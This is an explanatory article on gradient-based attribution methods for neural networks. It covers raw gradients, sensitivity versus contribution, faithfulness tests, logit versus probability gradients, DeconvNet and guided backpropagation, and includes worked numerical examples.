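# Gradient-based attribution: raw gradients, the masking of negative signals, and why both can mislead

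## What it means to attribute a network's output to its inputs

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Given an image that a network has classified as a cat, such a method returns an attribution, which is a set of numbers, one per pixel, meant to express how much each pixel contributed to the classification. Given a sentence, it returns one number per word. The simplest method takes the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input and uses it unmodified. This derivative is called the raw gradient or vanilla gradient. Several later methods alter the signal as it passes back through the network, often by discarding negative values, and produce much cleaner pictures.

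People mostly want attributions as evidence about a model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant findings and a developer who looks for the spurious feature behind an error. Lenders in the United States must by law tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and some have used attribution methods to extract those reasons from a machine-learning model.

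### From an image to a score

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. If the input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The linear classifier that Krishna (2026) describes in a University of Washington lecture multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, and adds a constant for each class, the bias b, to get one score for each of ten classes.

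A deep network stacks many such layers, with a nonlinear function between them. Without that function, the stack would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. The image networks where this history begins usually use the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer has no ReLU, so its outputs can be positive or negative. These raw scores, one per class, are called logits. The softmax then turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

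An attribution method explains one number, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, follow common practice in using the logit of the chosen class. The logit for "cat" does not depend on the scores for other classes, whereas its softmax probability depends on all of them and can rise merely because the score for "dog" fell.

### The gradient, layer by layer

A derivative measures how fast an output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input. Software computes it by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Each operation multiplies the signal it receives from the output side by its own local derivative and passes the result toward the input.

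Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, works through f = (x + y)·z with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. In the forward pass, the sum is 3 and f is −12. In the backward pass, the signal starts at 1. The multiplication sends −4 (the value of z) to the sum and 3 (the value of the sum) to z. The addition passes −4 unchanged to both x and y. As a check, raising x by 0.01 moves f to −12.04, a change of −4 times 0.01.

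Engineers mostly use backpropagation to train networks, differentiating an error with respect to the weights so they can adjust them. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and differentiates a logit with respect to the input.

The ReLU has a very simple derivative, 1 where its input was positive and 0 where its input was negative. On the backward pass it therefore works as a gate, already open or shut according to what happened on the forward pass. This rule is the forward mask. With it, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the entire backward pass as a product of matrices. For a network with three layers of weights and no ReLU after the last, the product is:

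gradient of the logit = W₁ᵀ M₁ W₂ᵀ M₂ W₃ᵀ v

The calculation runs from right to left. The vector v has a 1 in the position of the class to be explained and 0 everywhere else, so it selects one logit. W₃ᵀ is the transpose of the last weight matrix, with rows and columns swapped, so it carries a signal from the layer's output to its input. Multiplying it by v gives the weight from each unit in the layer below to the chosen logit. M₂ multiplies each weight by 1 if the unit's ReLU was on and by 0 if it was off. W₂ᵀ and M₁ repeat these two steps one layer down, and W₁ᵀ carries the signal to the pixels.

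The image affects this formula only through the masks. The weights are the same for every image, and the biases matter only because they help determine which ReLUs are on. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same quantity as a sum over all paths from a pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, except that paths through a ReLU that is off contribute nothing.

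A network small enough to work out on paper makes this concrete. Let two inputs feed two units, and let the logit be

S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (1, 2), the sum is 3 and the difference is −1, so only the sum unit is on, and S = 6. The backward signal starts as (2, 5), the mask reduces it to (2, 0), and the transposed first layer turns that into a gradient of (2, 2). At the input (2, 1), both units are on, S = 11, and the gradient is (7, −3). The derivative with respect to x₂ changes sign between the two inputs, even though the weights are the same.

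*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes how the ReLUs divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions. No ReLU switches on or off within a region, so the network there is exactly linear (plus a constant), and the gradient of a logit is the weight vector of the logit's linear function. Inside that region, the gradient therefore gives exactly how the logit changes with the input, rather than an approximation.

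### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a model computes a single linear score, S = w·x + b. The importance of feature xᵢ can mean two things, which are easily confused in ordinary speech. It can mean the score's sensitivity to the feature, which is wᵢ, because a small change in xᵢ changes S by wᵢ times that change. It can also mean the feature's contribution to the current score, which is wᵢxᵢ.

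Ancona and colleagues give an example where the two disagree. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The person has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂.

| Feature | Amount | Sensitivity | Contribution, from a baseline of zero | Contribution, from a baseline of $99,000 and $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | $100,000 | 1.05 | $105,000 | $1,050 |
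| x₂ | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Sensitivities are the better guide to where to put the next dollar, since a dollar in x₂ returns nearly ten times as much as a dollar in x₁. But x₁ contributes more than nine-tenths of the $115,000 total. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units also differ, since sensitivities are measured in output per unit of input and contributions in output alone.

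The last column, an addition to the example, shows how much a contribution depends on what the input is compared with. The formula wᵢxᵢ compares each feature with xᵢ = 0. Zero is a natural choice for money but less so for pixels, where it usually means black, and black can be informative. More generally, the contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features. If the baseline for x₁ is $99,000 because the person would have held that much anyway, most of x₁'s contribution vanishes and the ranking reverses. With either baseline, the contributions add up to the prediction for the input minus the prediction for the baseline. Later work made this property a requirement, called completeness.

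Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of the features' contributions to a prediction, relative to a baseline input. They include the baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

Much of the literature uses attribution, relevance, contribution and sensitivity as synonyms, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) observe in *Robust Explainability*. Ancona and colleagues do separate sensitivity from contribution, but they call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for language. A model can be sensitive to a position in a sentence, but whether the word there was important depends on the actual word.

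*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a regression experiment in which raw gradients consistently gave a score of about one to each of three features with linear effects. Those scores are correct as slopes, but they don't measure how far each feature moved a particular prediction, and the paper concludes that raw gradients are unsuitable for measuring such individual effects.

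### Faithfulness

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computes from the input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although every highlight is random. An explanation can therefore be demonstrably useful even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They also consider a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

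Measuring faithfulness is hard because the correct attribution is rarely known. Human judges cannot supply it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to grade the explanation, nobody would need the explanation. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of ramen that a network correctly classifies as a soup bowl. One method's map highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another's highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have relied on any of these, so we cannot tell which map is correct. For the same reason, a strange-looking map could mean either that the method has failed or that the network really uses strange evidence, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish the two.

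Sometimes there may be no single correct attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method gives x₁ all the credit because it is the smaller value and so sets the output. A method from the economics of cost-sharing gives each feature half. Both divisions add up to 1, and they concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". The function is completely known, so better tools for inspecting it would not show which division is correct.

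Researchers fall back on indirect tests, most commonly deleting the features with the highest scores and checking whether the output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may drop only because an image with deleted pixels may look like nothing in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to meet this objection by defining faithfulness with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model's training must have prepared it for inputs changed in that way. Few existing image classifiers would meet the training condition for deleted pixels.

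The tests can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures and show that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when the input changes. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency measures how well it holds up when only those features are kept. If a network can recognise a cat from either the ears or the whiskers, an explanation that includes only the ears does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the whiskers still support the prediction after the ears are removed. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to the explanations themselves, because a list of scores does not specify a claim about the model, so a tester has to choose one before testing it. This seems right,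 and it matters for raw gradients, which are exactly correct if the claim is about sensitivity.

### The reach of a derivative

The usual argument for reading a gradient as an attribution treats the network as roughly linear, with the gradient acting as the weights w. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, call this model too simplistic for a highly nonlinear network. A defender could reply that a ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space. *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025) writes the logits of a ReLU network without biases as the input multiplied by a single weight matrix, which is different for each input.

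The small network from earlier can serve as a test because it has no biases. At (1, 2) the gradient is (2, 2), so gradient times input gives 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which add up to the logit, 6. Measured against its absence, however, x₂ contributed −1, because lowering it to zero raises the logit from 6 to 7. As x₂ falls from 2 to 1, the slope stays at 2 and the logit drops to 4. The difference unit then switches on, the slope for x₂ becomes −3, and the logit rises to 7 as x₂ reaches zero. The gradient at (1, 2) is correct for small changes, but setting x₂ to zero moves the input outside the region where that gradient holds.

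A slope can also be zero for a feature that has already had its full effect, which is called saturation. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map with one score per input feature can satisfy both completeness and a weak requirement that the scores depend only on the linear function the network applies at that input. The first gradient maps, made between 2010 and 2013, used the slope at the input. Researchers have disputed ever since whether a derivative taken at one point can serve as an attribution at all.

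## 2010–2013: The first gradient maps

The term "saliency map" is older than the gradient maps it now describes. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (1995), Mørch, Kjems and colleagues trained networks to predict from a brain scan what the subject was doing, such as how often their eyes were moving. They defined the saliency of a point in the brain as the change in the network's training error when they removed that point from the input. For the eye-movement task, the map highlighted the visual cortex. But this method computes one map per network from all the training scans, so it cannot explain the prediction for a particular scan.

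### Explanation vectors

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining each prediction with an "explanation vector", the derivative of a class probability with respect to the input, evaluated at the input being explained. With two classes, it is the gradient of p(x), the model's probability for the positive class.

Some classifiers, such as the Gaussian process models used for chemistry, have a smooth formula for p(x) that can be differentiated directly. Others have no usable derivative. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns the most common label among the closest training examples, so its output jumps from one label to another and is flat in between. A support vector machine can have a smooth score, but with a common choice of settings the score fades to zero far from the training data. Beyond the outer edge of the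 negative class, the score therefore rises toward zero with distance, and its gradient points away from the positive class.

For these cases, Baehrens and colleagues built a smooth imitation of the classifier. They recorded the label it gave to each training point xᵢ and placed a bell-shaped bump k on each point. The imitation's probability for class c at x is the height of the bumps from points labelled c, as a share of the height of all the bumps:

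p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over points labelled c ÷ Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all points

The imitation has a derivative everywhere. The width of its bumps was chosen so that its predictions differed from the original classifier's as rarely as possible.

The imitation copies only the labels, so, as Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge, two classifiers that agree on every label get the same explanation, however differently they work inside. The most accurate imitation is also not always the most useful. In one example, the width that best matched a support vector machine gave zero vectors everywhere except near the class boundary, which was accurate because the classifier is flat elsewhere. Baehrens and colleagues thought a larger width more useful in practice because it gave arrows pointing to the boundary from further away. With a still larger width, some arrows pointed in the wrong direction.

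Baehrens and colleagues first used a nearest-neighbour classifier to separate the iris species *versicolor* from two others, based on a classic set of measurements of 150 flowers. Petal size mattered most, but in opposite directions, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones. In a second experiment, on handwritten twos and eights, the vectors showed which strokes to add to a two to make it an eight. They then changed the images step by step along the vectors. Some twos became eights, but some eights never became twos, and the vectors were less clear on test images than on training images.

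In the most persuasive experiment, Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 others. The inputs were counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these tend to cause mutations and that five others counteract them. When all 142 were ranked by average gradient, nine of the ten harmful substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth came 81st, probably because few compounds contained it. The five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The vectors also reproduced a known exception. A substructure called an epoxide usually makes a compound mutagenic, but not in steroids, where its gradient was close to zero.

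This is good evidence that the model had learned real chemistry and that its gradients revealed it. The problem also suits gradients unusually well, because a chemist who wants a safer drug asks what would happen if the molecule had one more or one fewer of some group, which is close to a question about sensitivity.

Baehrens and colleagues also described the method's main weakness. A class probability can peak at the centre of a cluster, where its gradient is zero even for the feature that separates the classes. Second derivatives can identify that feature but not the direction of its effect, and they are also zero where the probability is completely flat.

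### From explanation vectors to image maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, citing Baehrens and colleagues for a similar technique. Their network was convolutional, meaning that its early layers apply the same small filters across the whole image. They trained it to recognise 1,000 classes using 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet.

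They began with a linear classifier, S(I) = w·I + b for an image I. In that case, they wrote, it is easy to see that the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near a particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion supplies a substitute:

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w is the gradient of S at I₀

Collecting the constants gives w·I + b again, but the weights now depend on the image. Simonyan and colleagues ranked the pixels by the size of these weights. They also interpreted the map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and expected such pixels to lie on the object.

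A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each and kept the largest, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 become a single value of 0.9. They computed a map for each of ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, which their network also used when classifying, and averaged the ten maps.

Each gradient map needs only one backward pass. Methods that remove parts of the image and rerun the network need a pass for every part, and Ancona and colleagues mention cases where this took hours for a single image. Speed and simplicity help explain why the gradient map is still a standard starting point. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents it as the basic saliency method but warns that the maps tend to be noisy.

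### Logits and probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit, the class score before the softmax, rather than the probability that Baehrens and colleagues had used. They explained this choice when describing another technique in the same paper, which adjusts a blank image to raise a class's score as far as possible. A softmax probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall, so maximising the probability of "cat" need not make the image more like a cat. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less distinct.

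Probabilities also have a numerical problem. Write zₖ for the logit of class k and pₖ for its probability. The derivative of the probability of class c with respect to a pixel x is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂x)

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand use this formula in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* to show that the gradient vanishes as p_c approaches 0 or 1. The factor in front of the bracket is near 0 when p_c is, while a p_c near 1 leaves all the other probabilities near 0, so the sum almost equals ∂z_c/∂x and the terms in the bracket nearly cancel. With only two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference between the two logit gradients. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999, so the gradient is smallest for the most confident predictions.

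The shrinkage is less damaging to a picture than it sounds. The factor is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map for display removes it, unless the numbers are so small that the computer has rounded them to zero. The lasting difference lies in the bracket, which can be rewritten to give

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · Σ pₖ (∂z_c/∂x − ∂zₖ/∂x), summed over the other classes k

A probability map therefore compares the chosen class with its rivals, giving the most weight to the likeliest rivals. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for Grad-CAM, which makes coarser maps from the gradients at an inner layer. The paper describes the choice between logits and probabilities as still debated.

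Lerma and Lucas (2023) make the best case for probabilities in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 3, 2 and 1. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the classification, but a logit map can still show it as important. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every image could have very different logit maps, and *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this for Grad-CAM by altering a network. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they accept that logits may work better for methods affected by vanishing gradients.

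Experiments have not settled the matter. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the results of gradient-based methods fluctuated considerably between the two choices, although logits were better for locating features. Differentiating the difference between two logits, say "cat" minus "dog", avoids both problems. The gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident, and anything added to both logits cancels. However, the user must choose which rival class to compare with.

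### The localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues reported one quantitative test of their maps, an entry in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. For each image, a program could make five guesses, each consisting of a class and a box around the object. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a guess counted only if the class was right and the area the box shared with a true box was more than half of the area the two covered together.

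To get a bounding box from a gradient map, Simonyan and colleagues first used the map to segment the image. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest values as samples of the object and the 30% with the lowest values as samples of the background, and built a colour model from each. The GraphCut algorithm then used these models to divide the whole image into object and background. They drew the box around the largest connected object region. They added the colour step because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head.

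Simonyan and colleagues' entry had an error of 46.4%. The winner, a New York University network called OverFeat, had an error of 29.9%, and ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists no other entries for this task. OverFeat was trained on bounding boxes, while Simonyan and colleagues used only class labels. Their entry also had a lower error than their 2012 entry, an older kind of system that was trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0%.

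Part of the 46.4% error comes from classification, not the maps. The same team's single network left the correct class out of its five guesses for 17.7% of images, and these count as errors wherever the box is placed. If the localisation entry used the same guesses, it found an acceptable box for about 65% of the remaining images (53.6 out of 82.3).

The brightest pixels fell on the object often enough to be useful, even though the network was trained without object locations. It is harder to tell how much the gradient contributed to the result. GraphCut contributed a good deal, and Simonyan and colleagues did not report how well a fixed box in the middle of the image would have done, or GraphCut started from such a box.

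The test also cannot establish whether a map is faithful to the network. Suppose a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them. A faithful map would highlight the water and produce a bad box, while a method that ignored the network and outlined prominent objects would produce a good one. Checking whether the bright pixels drove the decision would require changing them and measuring the logit, which this test did not do. Simonyan and colleagues said their aim was to find where in the image a class appears.

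### Assumptions and absolute values

The method borrowed from linear models the idea that a large weight means an important pixel. Even in a linear model, a weight measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel rather than how much the pixel contributes to it. Applying the method to a deep network also assumes that the slope for tiny changes is a fair guide to the effect of large ones, such as removing the object.

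Taking absolute values then discards the signs of the derivatives. *A matter of attitude* (2023) explains that if a pixel's derivative is positive, brightening the pixel raises the score, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does. Without signs, the two explanations in the iris experiment, petals too small and petals too large, would look the same. Keeping only the largest absolute value across the colour channels loses more information. If a pixel's derivatives are 0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue, making it redder raises the score, but brightening all three colours equally does not change it. The map shows 0.5, the same as for a pixel where only brightness matters.

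Using the absolute value of the gradient can reasonably be defended for photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that it gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest this is because the sign depends on the surroundings. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball". They consider the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

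But the absolute value also merges evidence for a class with evidence against it. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, parts of the dog may lower the score for "cat", and the map can show them as brightly as the cat's ears. Ancona and colleagues left the method out of their comparison for this reason. They confirmed that inputs can contain negative evidence by showing that covering some pixels of a digit raised its score. On a large ImageNet network, however, all the gradient-based methods they tried were poor at predicting whether a pixel's effect was positive or negative. For such networks, the sign that Simonyan and colleagues discarded may not have been very reliable. They removed it only after an ordinary backward pass. The deconvolutional network, a rival method that they showed differs from backpropagation only at the ReLU, discards negative signals during that pass.

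## 2013–2014: Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard negative signals

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, to show what the units inside an image classifier respond to. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid recording how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so they can be displayed as small pictures. A fifth-layer filter acts on the outputs of the fourth layer, so a person can learn very little by looking at its weights. DeconvNet projects one strong response in such a layer back to the pixels to show the pattern that caused it.

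### Running a network in reverse

The deconvolution method came from a different kind of model. In *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Zeiler and Fergus (2010) trained a network without labels to reconstruct images from its feature maps. In 2013 they applied a similar method to a trained classifier, which had not been trained to reconstruct images, and used it only to examine the classifier's features.

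To examine one unit, they run an image forward through the classifier, keep that unit's activation and set every other activation in its layer to zero. They then work back through the layers, repeating three steps.

The first is unpooling. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map, which shrinks the map but loses that value's position. Suppose a window holds 1, 7, 3 and 2. Pooling passes on the 7, and DeconvNet stores a "switch", a record that the 7 came from the second position. If a signal of 4 comes back to this window, DeconvNet puts the 4 in the second position and zeros in the other three.

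Next, DeconvNet passes the signal through a ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that because the classifier's ReLUs make every feature map non-negative, a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be non-negative too. Their 2010 model had switches but no ReLU on the way down to the pixels.

The last step approximately reverses the filtering. On the forward pass, a filter reduces a patch to one number by taking a weighted sum. On the way back, DeconvNet multiplies each number by the filter's weights to fill a patch, then adds the patches where they overlap. This is equivalent to convolving with the filter flipped vertically and horizontally.

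Zeiler and Fergus applied deconvolution to the nine images that activated each feature map most strongly. The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. For one fifth-layer map, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

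Pictures of the first two layers also exposed faults in the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, including artefacts from moving the first filters four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus therefore used smaller filters and moved them two pixels at a time. Their redesigned network left the correct class out of its five guesses for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for their copy of the original.

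They checked the projections by sliding a grey square across three test images. When the square covered the region shown in a projection, the corresponding feature map's response dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the projections showed the right location. But the square was too coarse to test the fine edges that made the pictures persuasive, and any other method that highlighted the same region would also have passed.

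The same three images show why visualizing a hidden unit cannot explain a classification. In one, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to text on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another, the strongest map responded to faces, but the class probability depended on a dog. The backward pass has to start from the class score to explain a classification.

### Backpropagation with a different ReLU

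Simonyan and colleagues showed that this was possible by comparing DeconvNet with their own method layer by layer and finding that the calculations were nearly the same. At a convolution, both use the flipped filter. At a max-pooling layer, the derivative is 1 for the position that held the largest value and 0 for the others, so backpropagation sends the signal to the same place as DeconvNet's switch. The methods differ only at the ReLU. True backpropagation applies the forward mask, which is set by the forward pass, while DeconvNet applies the backward mask, which blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward pass.

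The 2014 version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* acknowledges the similarity and notes one more difference, which is that DeconvNet skips the contrast normalisation some networks apply between layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi found in *Salient deconvolutional networks* that skipping it had little effect on the pictures. DeconvNet also starts from the unit's activation, whereas backpropagation starts from 1, but this only multiplies the whole picture by a constant.

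The backward mask makes DeconvNet distinctive, and Zeiler and Fergus chose it at least partly by how the pictures looked. In a footnote to the 2014 version, they report that they also tried the forward mask and that the pictures were "significantly less clear".

### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a classifier without max-pooling, using convolutional layers that moved two pixels at a time to shrink the feature maps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its error of 9.08% was the lowest yet achieved without artificially enlarging the training set. They then scaled the design up to ImageNet and used DeconvNet to see what the larger network had learned.

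Without pooling there are no switches, and this changes what DeconvNet computes. DeconvNet replaces the forward masks M₁ and M₂ in the formula for the raw gradient, W₁ᵀ M₁ W₂ᵀ M₂ W₃ᵀ v, with ReLUs on the returning signal:

W₁ᵀ ReLU(W₂ᵀ ReLU(W₃ᵀ v))

This formula does not depend on the image, so it produces the same picture of a unit for every input and cannot explain a particular prediction.

Springenberg and colleagues first treated this as an advantage, since a picture that does not depend on an input image might show what a unit has learned in general. The method worked for the first three layers but failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure in higher ones. They reasoned that units in higher layers respond to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent them, and a reasonable reconstruction has to be tied to a particular input image.

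Their solution, guided backpropagation, applies both masks. It blocks the signal at a ReLU if the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass or if the signal coming back is negative. The forward mask makes the picture depend on the image, as the switches had done. Springenberg and colleagues justified the backward mask by saying that negative gradients correspond to neurons that lower the activation of the unit being visualised. Blocking them limits the picture to what excites the unit. The backward mask is the extra "guidance" from the higher layers that gives the method its name.

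Nie and colleagues later explained why DeconvNet had done better in networks with max-pooling. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the largest value in a pooling window usually belongs to an active unit. The switches send the signal only to these positions, which has roughly the same effect as the forward mask, so DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation. The match is imperfect because a window may contain no active units, or several, of which pooling selects only one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may cause the odd texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's pictures.

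To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their trained network so that DeconvNet would have switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Adding the pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a standard network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation still produced cleaner visualizations.

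All of this evidence was visual, and each comparison of the highest layers used four images. Springenberg and colleagues did not test whether changing the highlighted pixels would change the unit's activation. They stated in a figure caption that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation gives a true gradient.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, who studied the same combined rule under the name DeSaliNet, did more to separate the effects of the masks and switches. They compared eight versions of the backward pass, with and without each mask and with and without switches. When they left out switches, they sent the backward signal to the centre of each pooling window. The object's edges appeared only when the backward mask was on. Adding the forward mask made the edges much sharper, while switches improved the picture only slightly. In their example, using both masks without switches arguably gave a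 crisper picture than DeconvNet with switches. They noted that ordinary backpropagation is the only one of these versions with an immediate interpretation, as a derivative.

### The three rules side by side

Let z be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and r the signal that comes back to it from the output side. The expression 1[z > 0] equals 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The signal that each method passes on is:

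Raw gradient (forward mask): 1[z > 0] · r

DeconvNet (backward mask): 1[r > 0] · r

Guided backpropagation (both masks): 1[z > 0] · 1[r > 0] · r

There are four possible cases, shown here with a returning signal of 3 or −3.

| ReLU on the forward pass | Returning signal | Raw gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| On | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
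| Off | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe guided backpropagation as computing gradients while discarding any that become negative at a ReLU. DeconvNet departs further from the derivative because it also sends signals through units that were off and so contributed nothing to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues say in their main text that both methods pass signals only through ReLUs that are on, but this is true only of guided backpropagation.

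Discarding negative signals at each ReLU differs from deleting the negative values in a finished gradient map, because each mask changes which signals are combined in the layers below. After the last mask, the signal still passes through the first layer's weights, some of which are negative, so a masked map can contain negative values.

Implementations differ in where they apply the rules. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, a 2020 comparison of attribution methods, tested two versions of each masked method, one that changed every ReLU and one that changed only those in convolutional layers.

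### A worked example

A network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to show what the masks do to an attribution. Let the hidden units be

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

and let the logits of two classes be

S = h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃

T = h₁ + 2h₂ − 4h₃

The classes differ only in how much h₃ lowers their scores. At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 because its ReLU received −1, and h₃ is 3. This gives S = −2 and T = −11.

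For S, the signal arriving at the three hidden units is their weights, (1, 2, −1). The forward mask removes the 2 because h₂ was off. The backward mask removes the −1. Each method then multiplies what is left by the first-layer weights, which are (1, −1) for h₁, (−1, 1) for h₂ and (1, 1) for h₃. For example, the raw gradient is 1·(1, −1) − 1·(1, 1) = (0, −2).

| Method | Signal kept for S | Attribution for S | Signal kept for T | Attribution for T |
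|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (1, 0, −1) | (0, −2) | (1, 0, −4) | (−3, −5) |
| DeconvNet | (1, 2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Small changes to the inputs confirm the raw gradient. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 leaves S at −2, because h₁ and h₃ both grow by 0.1 and these increases cancel in S. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 lowers S to −2.2.

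Both masked methods nevertheless give x₁ a nonzero score. Guided backpropagation counts the positive effect of x₁ through h₁ and drops the equal negative effect through h₃. DeconvNet also drops the negative effect, but adds a signal through h₂, which was off. DeconvNet gives x₂ a positive score even though raising x₂ lowers S. Because this network has no pooling, DeconvNet would return the same scores, (−1, 1), for every input.

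The masked methods do not claim to compute a derivative, so removing an input altogether may be a fairer test than changing it slightly. They still get signs wrong. Setting x₁ to zero raises S from −2 to 1, so x₁ was lowering the score by 3. The raw gradient of zero misses this effect, and guided backpropagation's score of 1 has the wrong sign. DeconvNet gets the sign right for x₁ but wrong for x₂, since setting x₂ to zero also raises S, to 0.

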